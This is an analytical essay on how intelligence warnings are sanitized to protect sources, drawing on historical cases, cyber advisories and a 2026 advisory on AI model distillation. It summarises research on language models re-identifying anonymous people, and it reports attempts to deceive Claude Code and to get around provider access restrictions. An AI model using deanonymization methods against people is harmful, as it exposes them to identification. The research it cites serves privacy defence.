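How sure the target must be before it acts depends on what the precaution costs. A smuggler may replace his phones if he thinks there is a 10 percent chance they are compromised, because phones are cheap. A government that would have to replace the cipher machines in all its embassies will probably want more evidence first.

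### The mosaic problem

Clues also add up across warnings. Suppose the smuggler hears of five vague warnings, each about a different cargo and each twice as likely if there is a tap as if there isn't. His belief that there is a tap rises from 5 percent to 10, 17, 30, 46 and finally 63 percent, nearly as high as one precise warning would have taken it. This assumes the warnings are independent evidence. If one talkative dockworker could explain all five, the smuggler should raise his belief much less.

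A pool of suspects can shrink even faster. For example, one of a ministry's 400 employees might be passing secrets to a foreign service, which issues three warnings over a year based on that employee's information.

| Warning | Employees who knew the fact behind it | Employees who knew this fact and all the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 80 |
| Second | 60 | 12 |
| Third | 50 | 2 |

An officer who checked the three warnings one at a time might approve them all, because each leaves at least 50 suspects, but together they leave two. The pool would shrink more slowly if the same senior staff learned everything, because the three lists would then largely overlap.

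The method also assumes there is only one leaker. If the first warning came from one employee and the others from a second, the two people left at the end may both be innocent. If the service was reading the ministry's email all along, no employee is guilty.

The mosaic theory holds that items of little use alone can become significant in combination, according to Free Government Information's summary of the legal scholar David Pozen's account in *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts this as a fact but points out that people usually offer it as an argument. American agencies have increasingly relied on it since 2001 to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests, according to Just Security.

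This argument can be made against releasing almost any fact, since almost any fact might help someone identify the source when combined with other information. An official who uses it to block a warning should at least be able to say what that other information is and who is likely to have it. That requires a record of earlier warnings, including those that other agencies sent.

### Flight 007, 1983

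A Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 on 1 September 1983, after the airliner strayed into Soviet airspace. Japanese stations had recorded the fighter pilot's radio. NSA linguists worked through the tapes overnight and took them to the White House, where officials wanted to know whether the pilot had tried to warn the airliner. Johnson reports that the linguists had heard no attempt to warn or even identify it.

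President Reagan played part of the recording on television on 5 September. In the Reagan Library's text of his address, he says that Japanese ground sites made the recording and caught only the pilots' side of the conversation. The next day Jeane Kirkpatrick, his ambassador to the United Nations, played the tapes to the Security Council, as *In 1983, the Soviets Shot Down a Passenger Plane* (2026) recounts. Moscow admitted the same day that its forces had shot down the airliner.

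Reagan had named the partner and revealed that its receivers could not pick up the ground controllers. The NSA then accidentally exposed another weakness. Its first transcript left out a line garbled by static. On 9 September the chief of the Soviet general staff, Nikolay Ogarkov, said on television that the pilot had fired cannon bursts. An NSA linguist then recognised the garbled words, and the agency had to correct the transcript. A Soviet officer who compared the two versions could tell how poor the reception had been during that line.

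Johnson still concludes that releasing the voice tapes and flight tracking did "virtually no damage", because the Soviets had known for years what the Americans could hear. The harm he documents was to relations with Japan. The White House press secretary had explained a delay in producing the tapes by mentioning difficulties with the Japanese language, and the role of the very private Japanese service soon became public. The service then received instructions that restricted its help in later cases. According to the NSA article in The Intercept, concern persisted in the relationship until at least the end of the Cold War.

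Johnson wrote for readers with high clearances, so he had little reason to play down the damage. But the in-house article draws largely on his book, so it does not independently confirm his account. Johnson considered the White House's later leaks more harmful than the tapes, but outsiders cannot check that claim because censors removed the details.

### The Libyan messages, 1986

In the spring of 1986 the NSA intercepted three Libyan messages about an attack in Berlin. The first, which the agency reported on 26 March, indicated that Libya's mission in East Berlin would attack Americans. In the second, on 4 April, the sender told Libyan officials to expect results the next morning, but the message was too vague for anyone to prevent the attack. Early on 5 April a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. It killed an American soldier and a Turkish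 woman and injured 230 people. In the third message, the sender reported success and boasted that nobody could detect Libya's involvement.

American aircraft bombed Libya on 14 April, and Reagan explained why on television. He gave the date, direction and gist of each message, so a Libyan clerk could have found all three messages in the files. The chance that anyone would know all this without reading them was close to zero. "It could only have been SIGINT" (signals intelligence), Johnson writes. He contrasts the speech with the Second World War, when commanders who acted on intercepts had plausible cover.

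The White House had been more careful with its allies. Reagan's envoys described the intelligence aloud to European heads of government, disclosing it without releasing it, but the speech then made much of this caution pointless.

Some of the damage is on record. On 18 April Tripoli ordered the foreign posts of al-Marafiq, the organisation whose man in East Berlin had sent the messages, to stop communicating in cipher. The speech may have prompted the order, but so may press reports. *U.S. News & World Report* had indicated on 7 April that the United States was reading Libyan messages, and the *Financial Times* gave further details three days after the speech. The released text does not show how long this lasted or what the NSA could read afterwards.

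The NSA's reaction to the exposure also slowed its own reporting. Johnson describes how the agency moved its terrorism reports into a new compartment called Spectre, which at first allowed only paper copies for a fixed list of readers. The State Department and the National Security Council staff, who needed warnings of further attacks, complained about the delays, and the agency had to relax the rules.

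Other claims of damage are harder to assess. The NSA's director, William Odom, spoke of "just deadly losses" in electronic spying on Libya. He blamed news reports and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, refused to give details. Intel Today's *On This Day* (2024) cites a 2020 Washington Post article that concluded Reagan appeared to have jeopardised a much larger operation. In that operation, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to many governments, including Libya's. If other customers had inferred from the speech that their machines were compromised, the loss would have spread far beyond Libya, but the article's cited conclusion is only that the operation appeared to have been put at risk.

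Even this much detail did not settle the argument at once. Seymour Hersh reported in his magazine article *Target Qaddafi* (1987) that West Germany immediately challenged the evidence, and that some NSA experts also had doubts because the White House had bypassed the normal channels for translating and interpreting the messages. Johnson, by contrast, describes an NSA team decrypting and translating the third message. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, eventually accepted the American case, according to Time's *Hitting the Source*.

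### The laptop plot, 2017

President Trump met the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, and ambassador, Sergey Kislyak, in the Oval Office on 10 May 2017. Five days later the Washington Post reported that he had told them about an Islamic State plot to use laptop computers on aircraft. The Gazette's *Trump revealed highly classified information to Russian foreign minister and ambassador* reprints the story, which relied on unnamed current and former officials. They said the information came from a partner that had not agreed to let the United States share it with Russia. The arrangement was so sensitive that the United States had withheld details even from allies.

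Other news organisations soon identified the partner as Israel. According to The Algemeiner's *Israel Was Source of Classified Intelligence Trump Gave to Russia* (2017), Israel had earlier urged the Americans to handle the intelligence carefully. WSOC-TV reported that the White House denied Trump had shared anything sensitive.

The reports differ on what Trump had put at risk. The New Arab's *Trump 'intel leak' put Israeli 'IS spy' in danger* repeats an ABC News claim that he might have endangered an Israeli spy inside the Islamic State. IBTimes UK describes a later New York Times report, based on two American officials, that Israel had learned of the plot by hacking. Israel may have had both sources, but if it had only the hacking, there was no spy to endanger. Neither claim establishes that Israel lost a source.

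The anonymous officials also widened the exposure they were complaining about. After the meeting, Russia knew that the United States had the information, and it could have told others. Once the stories appeared, the Islamic State knew too, and it also knew which country to suspect.

### Can a language model do the detective work?

Researchers have recently tested how well AI language models can identify the person behind a cleaned text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) argues that people usually judge such a text by whether names and other explicit identifiers remain, and overlook subtler clues.

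*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed the direct identifiers and let a model search the web. It correctly named 226 users, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The model also named nine of 33 scientists from real interviews, although the researchers could check those matches only by hand. People who advertise their identity are easier to find than people who hide it, so the 67 percent figure is probably too high for the average anonymous account.

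For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew the right answer in every case. The five best of 15 model configurations named 47 to 48 percent of the people. Three models could name 15 to 28 percent without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. When the right name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person 91 percent of the time, so the hard part was finding the right page.

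The researchers then edited 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and had 12 configurations try again. Their edits resemble techniques that intelligence drafters use.

| Edit | Average share identified | Nearest technique |
|---|---|---|
| No further editing | 75% | None |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 62% | Deleting the attribution |
| Mask them, then reword the text | 46% | Paraphrase |
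| Cut phrases that a trained model marked as risky | 35% | Omission |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34% | Cover story |

These averages make the protection look better than it is, because a source has to be safe from the best attacker. After the masking, at least one model still identified 85 percent of the people. Some models treated the false details as errors in the transcript and named the right person anyway. Misdirection can also hurt bystanders. When a model had the right name in its search results but gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82 percent of the time.

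Language models can also sanitize text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a system that first searches the web to find which details in a text could identify the speaker. It rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details, and marks every passage that had to change. It then drafts several replacements for the marked passages and picks the version that reveals the least. If versions tie, it picks the one that keeps the most useful content.

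The researchers tested this on 53 real interviews whose speakers earlier attacks had apparently identified. Three attacking models identified 26 to 40 of the speakers after standard software had masked the names, but zero to seven after the new system had rewritten the interviews. The rewritten texts kept 72 to 76 percent of the useful information, compared with 96 percent after masking alone. A different method, which replaces words at random to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, protected every speaker at its strictest setting but preserved none of the useful information. Li and colleagues offer no such guarantee for their system.

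### From interviewees to informants

None of these researchers tested intelligence reports, but some of their findings should apply there. Removing names leaves combinations of details that can identify someone, and rewording protects less than cutting the right details. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) recommends testing a document with a re-identification attack before releasing it. An intelligence officer could give a draft warning, together with all the earlier ones, to a model that has not seen the original reports and ask it where the information came from. A correct guess would be a good reason to revise the draft, but a wrong guess would be weak evidence that the draft is safe, because the target has records the model has never seen.

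The success rates do not apply to tearlines. The interviewees answered eight questions about their own lives, at about a hundred words per answer, and the models could search for matching web pages. A warning about the *Corvina* may be two sentences long and contain nothing about the source. An informant has no web page that mentions his spying, and the source may be a tapped phone instead of a person.

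In other ways a security service has an easier task than the models had. Lermen and colleagues point out that a match is easier to find when there are fewer candidates and when the right one is more likely to be among them. A ministry looking for a leak can start with 400 employees instead of everyone on the internet, and it knows who attended which meeting. It may not need a name either, since it can change every cipher or transfer every suspect on suspicion alone.

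A security service can also run its own experiment, which the models could not do with a finished interview. If three warnings have narrowed the suspects to two, the service can tell each one about a different berth and see which berth the police watch.

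## Is a warning believed when its evidence has been removed?

The details that help a target find a source also help an honest recipient decide whether to believe a warning. A port officer who knew that the shipping agent himself had mentioned berth 14 on the phone would have little doubt about the rifles on the *Corvina*. Each detail the drafter removes to protect the source gives the officer less reason to believe the warning, until only the sender's word is left, perhaps with a label such as "potentially credible".

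His belief then depends on what he thinks of the sender, because a careful service and one that exaggerates could send the same warning, word for word. Suppose that of 1,000 small cargo ships, 100 carry weapons, and a foreign service warns him about 80 of those. If he thinks the service is careful and warns about only 45 of the 900 innocent ships, he should put the chance that a ship it warns about carries weapons at 80 in 125, or 64 percent. If he thinks it exaggerates for political reasons and would warn about 360 innocent ships, the chance is 80 in 440, or 18 percent.

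### How Washington and London disclosed Russia's plans

In October 2021 President Biden's advisers briefed him on intercepts, human-source reports and satellite images that together indicated Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine on several fronts. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reconstructs what the administration did next. It relies heavily on interviews that officials gave to Politico and the Washington Post after the invasion had proved them right, so it may make the allies' doubts look weaker than they did at the time.

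Biden himself decided to release some of the intelligence. The BBC's *Ukraine* credits Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, with pushing for it. Officials from several agencies listed what they wanted to share, and intelligence experts, who would not reveal sources or methods, told them which parts they could release. The agencies remained hesitant, but the White House argued that early exposure might deny President Putin an excuse to invade.

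The United States warned its allies first. At a summit in Rome at the end of October, Biden gave some details to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November Haines briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members, using intelligence that her staff had downgraded for the meeting. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors agreed with her. French and German officials saw no good reason for Russia to invade and thought it had too few troops to occupy Ukraine.

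The doubters asked for more proof and received some. But according to the Washington Post's later investigation, excerpted on Seenthis, the Americans and the British withheld the raw intercepts and the nature of their human sources, which had been essential to working out Putin's plans. This especially frustrated the French and the Germans, who had suspected for years that the United States and Britain sometimes withheld evidence to make their conclusions look firmer than they were.

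The public releases began on 3 December, when the White House deliberately leaked a declassified document to the Washington Post. Outsiders could check some of the claims that followed much more easily than others.

| Date | What American officials made public | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops in early 2022. | The troops already in place, yes. The plan, no. |
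| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives were ready to stage a fake attack on their own side. | No |
| 20 January | Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Washington named four people. | Hardly |
| 28 January | Russia was moving blood supplies and field hospitals towards the border. | The hospitals, perhaps. The blood, no. |
| 3 February | Russia planned a fake video of a massacre, with corpses and actors. | Only if the video appeared |
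| 16 February | Russia had added perhaps 7,000 troops while claiming to withdraw. | Partly, from satellite photographs |

Britain made its own disclosures, including details of a Russian plan to install particular people as a puppet government in Kyiv. It also analysed the intelligence about the fake video and publicly agreed with the Americans.

### What Ukraine heard

In November a senior American official told Dmytro Kuleba, the Ukrainian foreign minister, to start digging trenches. Kuleba recalled that he asked for details and "there were none". In January the CIA's director, William Burns, gave President Zelensky a much fuller account in Kyiv, including a Russian plan to seize Hostomel airport and fly in troops to capture the capital. Zelensky and others were still frustrated that the Americans would not say more about their sources.

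On the evening of 22 February, senior officials in Washington learned that the invasion was about to start while Kuleba was in the State Department building. Two officials drafted a version that could be shared with him, and one of them, Brett Holmgren, obtained clearance within 15 minutes, whereas the normal rules give an originator about seven working days. Kuleba later said he was told which Russian units would attack, their targets and the order in which they would move. He advised Zelensky to prepare the country for war. The extra detail may have persuaded him, but Putin's recognition of two breakaway Ukrainian regions as independent the day before was also a warning.

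### The memory of Iraq

In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, had played intercepted conversations and shown satellite photographs to the United Nations Security Council to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. The weapons did not exist. Powell showed far more of his evidence than Haines did, and the episode also shows that a genuine intercept can support a false conclusion.

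The French and German governments had not forgotten. François Heisbourg, a longtime adviser to French officials, told the Post that people considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". In the port officer's terms, they thought Washington would warn about many innocent ships. Some Europeans also remembered that, a few months earlier, Washington had badly overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive the withdrawal of American troops.

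Iraq had also changed practice in London. The BBC describes the British use of intelligence in 2003 as haphazard and improvised. By 2021 such material had to be formally assessed before the government could use it. Some British officials accepted that the threat was real only after the Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues the government's agreed intelligence judgments, called an invasion "highly likely" late that year.

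### Would more evidence have convinced the doubters?

*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) attributes the disbelief largely to what the recipients already thought and wanted. French military intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian build-up, but its analysts concluded that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Putin had better options. They were right about the cost, since American officials put Russian casualties at 300,000 by August 2023, but they had assumed that Putin would weigh it as they did. Bruno Kahl, the head of German foreign intelligence, reportedly told Burns just before the invasion that it was not going to happen, and he was in Ukraine when it began.

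Zelensky also thought an invasion would be irrational, and he had practical reasons to play down the threat. Estimates put the cost of the invasion scare at more than $15 billion, and he feared that panic would drive people out of the country. His military commander, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, but political obstacles held him back. Even a Ukrainian leader who fully believed the Americans might have said much the same in public.

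Two comparisons support this view. The Baltic and French ambassadors heard the same briefing from Haines and reached opposite conclusions. In London, where officials had access to intelligence that Britain had helped to collect, some still reacted with near-disbelief. Neither comparison is perfect, because the Baltic states had their own intelligence on Russia and British officials did not all see the same reports.

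But the missing evidence probably mattered too. French military intelligence changed its mind on the evening before the attack, after NATO allies sent it more intelligence. An official told the BBC that disbelief was sometimes hard to overcome because the source could not be shared. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, the Americans for withholding proof and the governments that misjudged Putin for doubting the warning.

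Some of the doubt was also reasonable. According to The Intercept (2022), the CIA reported in classified documents in December and January that Putin had not yet decided to invade, although Burns later recalled leaving Moscow in November convinced that he had. Kahl's statement in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not made the decision was close to the CIA's reported view. If Putin had not yet decided, the Americans could not have supplied proof that he had.

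After a month of briefings, NATO's two camps had not settled their disagreement, but they agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right. In LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), Sullivan describes the bargain as the Americans taking diplomacy seriously if the doubters took planning seriously. A government that puts the chance of an invasion at 10 percent can still see the sense in a contingency plan, but Ukraine had to decide whether to mobilise its army, which is much harder to justify on the same estimate.

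### What the releases cost

The disclosures did not stop the invasion, but American and British officials believe the disclosures disrupted Russia's plans, made it harder for Moscow to present the war as defensive, and helped the West respond faster and with less disagreement.

How much the releases have harmed sources is much less clear. Jones argues that every release, however carefully vetted, reveals to the target which people or organisations American intelligence is watching, and so helps it tighten its security. Burns did not report any loss of access, but he said he expected the practice to continue only as "the exception, not the rule", because careless handling is the surest way to lose access to good intelligence.

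There is some evidence that collection survived the early releases. Jones cites American intercepts in which Russian intelligence and military personnel were disturbed that Washington had exposed their plans, so the United States could still intercept at least some Russian communications. The releases also described plans in general terms, unlike Reagan's 1986 speech on Libya, which gave the dates of individual messages. Russia could still have found and closed other sources without anyone announcing it.

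ASPI's *Presenting intelligence* notes that Philip Flood, who led Australia's 2004 inquiry into its intelligence agencies, saw a risk that public exposure would make analysts more cautious in their judgments.

### The concert hall near Moscow

On 22 March 2024 gunmen from the Islamic State killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow. The United States had warned Russia privately on 6 March, and its embassy issued a public alert the next day. Under its "duty to warn" policy, the United States alerts other countries, including adversaries, to credible threats of such attacks. It seldom names the target to an adversary, because that could reveal how it learned of the plot.

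In 2024, the United States privately gave Russia a much more specific warning than the one it made public, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Embassy in Moscow Warns of 'Imminent' Terrorist Attack* (2024) gives the wording of the public version.

| | Private warning to Russia | Public embassy alert |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Crocus City Hall and a synagogue | Large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts |
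| Attackers | The Islamic State | "Extremists" |
| Timing | Possibly within days | The next 48 hours |
| Advice | Not known | Americans should avoid large gatherings |

Russia seems to have taken the warning seriously at first. On 7 March its security service, the FSB, announced that it had prevented an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. A 15-year-old who worked in the hall's cloakroom said that managers had warned staff of a possible attack and that security checks had become stricter, with trained dogs. No attack came for two weeks, and on 19 March Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as "outright blackmail" meant to intimidate and destabilise Russian society. Three days later the gunmen attacked the hall and met no significant resistance. Russian media reported that specialised police took more than an hour to arrive.

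Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said afterwards that the American information was "too general" and did not let Russia fully identify the attackers. The Kyiv Post reported a similar complaint from the FSB's director. If the Post's account is right, the complaint is only partly fair. Russia needed names to arrest the gunmen beforehand, but it could have guarded the hall without them. The timing was a weakness, however. The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* describes the warning as right about the venue but imprecise about the date, and some American officials guessed that the Russians had relaxed when no attack came.

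The claim that Washington named the hall comes from unnamed American officials, who had an obvious reason to contradict the Kremlin. The White House confirmed that it had passed on information about a planned attack in Moscow, but not that it had named the venue. Two newspapers reported that the venue was named, but they may have relied on the same officials.

Putin's reaction in 2024 is hard to explain by missing evidence alone. In 2017 and 2019 he had thanked the Americans for information that helped to stop attacks in St. Petersburg. By 2024 the United States was arming Ukraine and helping it to find Russian targets, and Putin had just told the FSB that its most important work was in the war. A warning can even lead people to suspect its sender. *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn’t mean the US ordered it* (Asiedu and Jacobson, 2024) rebuts a social media post that treated the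 embassy's alert as proof that Washington was behind the massacre.

Iran had received a similar American warning that January, before Islamic State bombers killed at least 95 people in the city of Kerman. American officials said the intelligence was specific enough that it might have helped Iran prevent the bombing. Two failures in three months do not show that adversaries usually ignore such warnings, because foiled attacks attract far less attention than massacres.

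### What makes a bare warning easier to believe

A sender that cannot show its evidence can still include claims the recipient can check, preferably ones that bear on the point in dispute. Everyone could see the Russian troops near Ukraine, but troops are almost as likely to gather for a bluff as for an invasion, so photographs of them did little to settle what Putin intended. Blood supplies were a better clue, because they are much less necessary for a bluff. Gustafson and colleagues count them among the key signs that an attack was coming.

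In Moscow, the FSB's announcement about the synagogue could have served the same purpose. If the private warning had led the FSB to that plot, the FSB had confirmed half of what the Americans said and had good reason to take the other half seriously. But the FSB may already have been following the plotters, in which case it learned little new about the synagogue from the warning.

Commercial and open sources give recipients evidence they can examine without access to the sender's secrets. Journalists and private researchers followed the Russian build-up using Maxar satellite images and social media posts. Jim Hockenhull, a former chief of British defence intelligence, later described such material as a screen onto which analysts could project their assessments. Commercial and open material also works as a genuine cover source, because a government can cite a photograph that anyone can buy.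 Recipients still have to check that a supposedly independent report does not simply repeat the original government claim.

A record of accuracy makes a warning easier to believe even when recipients can't check the evidence. Gustafson and colleagues think that the Ukraine warnings partly restored the reputation that American and British intelligence had lost over Iraq. But officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Kahl later said that the Americans and the British had got the timing right only after getting it wrong earlier.

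Successful warnings add less to this record than they should. If Russia dropped its plan for the fake video because Washington had exposed it, a sceptic could still conclude there had never been a plan. Senders can also damage their own reputation. After the invasion, one American official said of some releases that "it doesn't have to be solid intelligence", because the aim was to speak before Putin acted. Gustafson and colleagues warn that releasing such low-confidence claims could destroy the trust the earlier warnings had built.

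It also helps to ask for a precise protective step that the recipient can reasonably take while still in doubt. NATO's doubters took such a step when they agreed to plan. "Avoid large gatherings over the next 48 hours" was precise and easy to follow, but it expired 13 days before the attack. A sender unsure of the date could ask for extra guards at a named hall until further notice and regularly tell the recipient whether the threat still stands.

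## How do agencies publish cyber and AI warnings drawn from secret collection?

A company can often test a warning about hackers against evidence on its own computers, whereas the managers of Crocus City Hall could not test the American warning before the gunmen came. If an agency publishes the internet address of a server that a spy group uses, any network manager can search the company's records for connections to it without having to trust the agency. A match will convince the manager more than a description of the agency's sources would.

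Cyber agencies sanitize classified knowledge of an intrusion before publishing it in an advisory. Most readers of these advisories work for private companies and have no security clearance, but the hackers can read them too. Cyber warning is the closest existing practice to AI incident warning, which would also have to help engineers outside government find a problem in software.

### A warning from thirteen countries

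On 27 August 2025, the United States and 12 other countries (by Mo's count in *China rejects cyberattack allegations by US and allies*, 2025) issued an advisory about hackers working for the Chinese state. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, described a deliberate and sustained campaign to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world.

The agencies said the hackers mainly targeted routers, especially those of telecommunications companies. The hackers got in through flaws that manufacturers had already announced and fixed. The agencies listed these flaws, the internet addresses the hackers had used between August 2021 and June 2025, and digital fingerprints of a program that moved stolen files. They warned that some of the addresses were old and that defenders should investigate them before blocking them.

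The agencies also wrote that they had not seen the hackers use any previously unknown flaw, which meant defenders should start with the ordinary repairs. But if the hackers did have such a flaw, the statement could also have revealed to them that 13 governments had missed it.

The agencies' main advice was to install the patches, look for unexplained changes to router settings and restrict who could administer the equipment. They also told victims to work out how far an intrusion had spread before removing the hackers, and to keep the investigation secret. Hackers may be reading the administrators' email, and if they learn that one of their entry points has been found, they can prepare others.

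The agencies attributed the campaign to the Chinese state partly by naming three Chinese companies, which they said supplied China's army and Ministry of State Security. They did not explain how they had connected the companies to the intrusions. They noted a partial overlap with a group that private security firms call Salt Typhoon, so sceptical readers could consult those firms' reports.

The agencies disclosed little about detection except that they had drawn on investigations by governments and industry. They did not separate the addresses found in victims' records from any that came from secret collection. A hacker who saw his server on the list therefore had to consider victims, security firms and intelligence services in 13 countries as possible sources.

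China rejected the accusation. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China opposed both hacking and spreading disinformation for political ends. Network managers could search for the listed addresses whichever side they believed.

### Why an exact indicator cannot be paraphrased

Security staff call such traces indicators of compromise. Suppose an agency is reading a hacking group's private messages and learns that the group controls a server at the address 203.0.113.47. The drafter of the *Corvina* warning could write "a small cargo ship" and still give the police something to look for, but a cyber warning that gives only the first three numbers of the address fits 256 addresses. A company that blocked them all might cut off 255 harmless ones.

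A file's hash, a fingerprint that software calculates from the whole file, leaves even less room for approximation. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and a hash that is even slightly wrong won't match the file.

The drafter can instead look for the same indicator in less sensitive records. If the hackers have used the server against a company, the company's logs should contain the address. The agency can ask the company to check its traffic for a particular week and, once staff find the connection, publish the address as something a victim saw. The log then covers for the secret source, as reconnaissance flights did for Ultra. This cover is believable because the hackers know that every connection can leave a record at the other end.

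This works only if the hackers have used the server. If they rented it yesterday and have mentioned it only in private messages, no victim can have seen it. Publishing the address would give defenders an early start, but it would also alert the hackers that somebody is reading their messages or watching the company that rents them servers.

Private firms often have the indicators already, because a security company or software maker may see attacks on thousands of customers. They can also send warnings that governments would find awkward to send. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a reporter's description of an AI-assisted tool, built by the American firm Calif, that could get into accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. According to the reporter, WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had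 fixed the problem after Calif notified it. No official had to declassify anything, and Tencent could check the flaw on its own systems.

If there is no second source, the drafter can describe the hackers' behaviour instead, such as administrators logging in at unusual hours. Such a description can be useful even if it is loose, although it produces more false alarms. It also stays useful for longer, because a hacker can rent a new server in minutes and change a program's hash by altering one character, but needs more time to change how he works. Addresses are a particularly poor guide when hackers route their traffic through other people's hijacked equipment, because the address then belongs to an innocent owner. CISA's 2026 advisory *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices* covers this practice.

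### The Traffic Light Protocol

An agency or company can also send indicators to selected defenders before publishing them, or without publishing them at all. It usually marks these indicators under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that a British government body devised in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of computer incident response teams, now maintains the protocol. The current version, from 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

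| Label | With whom a recipient may share the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other power companies, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Recipients who want to share more widely than the label allows must ask the sender, much as holders of an ORCON report must ask the originator. But TLP is a convention with no legal force of its own, and it does not override freedom of information laws. Someone who forwards a TLP:RED message breaks a promise and may also break a contract or a law, but the usual penalty is that the sender stops sharing.

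Because the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) has no legal force, a Brazilian bank and a Japanese ministry can both follow its labels without clearances or a treaty. For the same reason, TLP cannot replace classification. An American official who holds a classified indicator must get it declassified, or find it in an unclassified source, before sending it to an uncleared company under any TLP colour.

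A TLP:CLEAR document can reach many people who can't use it. WaterISAC, which serves water utilities, passed on an advisory about the training of AI models two days after three American agencies published it, in a notice titled *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

That advisory concerned distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this without permission since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models. A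 token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to its scale and to how the companies had obtained access. According to the advisory, the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

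The advisory lists the American models each company took from, 12 for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot, and the skills each wanted, such as legal work or software engineering. It gives no account names, sample prompts or number of requests for either company, and does not explain how the agencies traced the requests to them. Some of the agencies' claims could have come from the American companies' records, but others would have needed different evidence.

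| Claim in the advisory | Could an American AI company see this in its own records? |
|---|---|
| MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into believing it was a MiniMax product. | Yes, in the prompts |
| StepFun took data from several Claude and GPT models. | Yes for its own models, if it could link the accounts to StepFun |
| The companies spread their requests across many providers. | Only its own share of the traffic |
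| Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. | The requests, but not the training |
| The Chinese government was probably aware. | No |

The last two claims are the most likely to rest on secret collection, but they don't prove that any took place. Researchers can sometimes infer what a model was trained on by comparing its answers with another model's, and the agencies may have inferred Beijing's awareness from the scale of the activity. Either explanation would make it harder for Moonshot to conclude that it had a spy.

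American companies had already published similar accusations with more exact figures. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and thousands of fraudulent accounts used by DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using about 25,000 such accounts. The agencies could therefore publicly accuse four of the six companies without exposing a secret source. But if they relied on the same Anthropic records, their advisory does not independently confirm what Anthropic said.

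### Details that an outsider can check

Some of the advisory's details are wrong or odd. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek took data from 12 models to train R1 and V3. One of the 12 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3, but then their dates are wrong. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and use.

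These mistakes make the rest of the accusation harder to trust, because model names and dates are among the few things an outsider can check. The mistakes do not disprove the accusation, and they may come from merging several companies' reports or from an editor who removed exact dates.

The evidence that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development is also weaker than the evidence that they did it. The agencies inferred its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of that. This small share does not show that distillation was unimportant, because a small number of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools. To establish how much distillation mattered, the agencies would need evidence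 from inside the Chinese companies, or experiments that trained similar models with and without the distilled data.

### What the advice gave away

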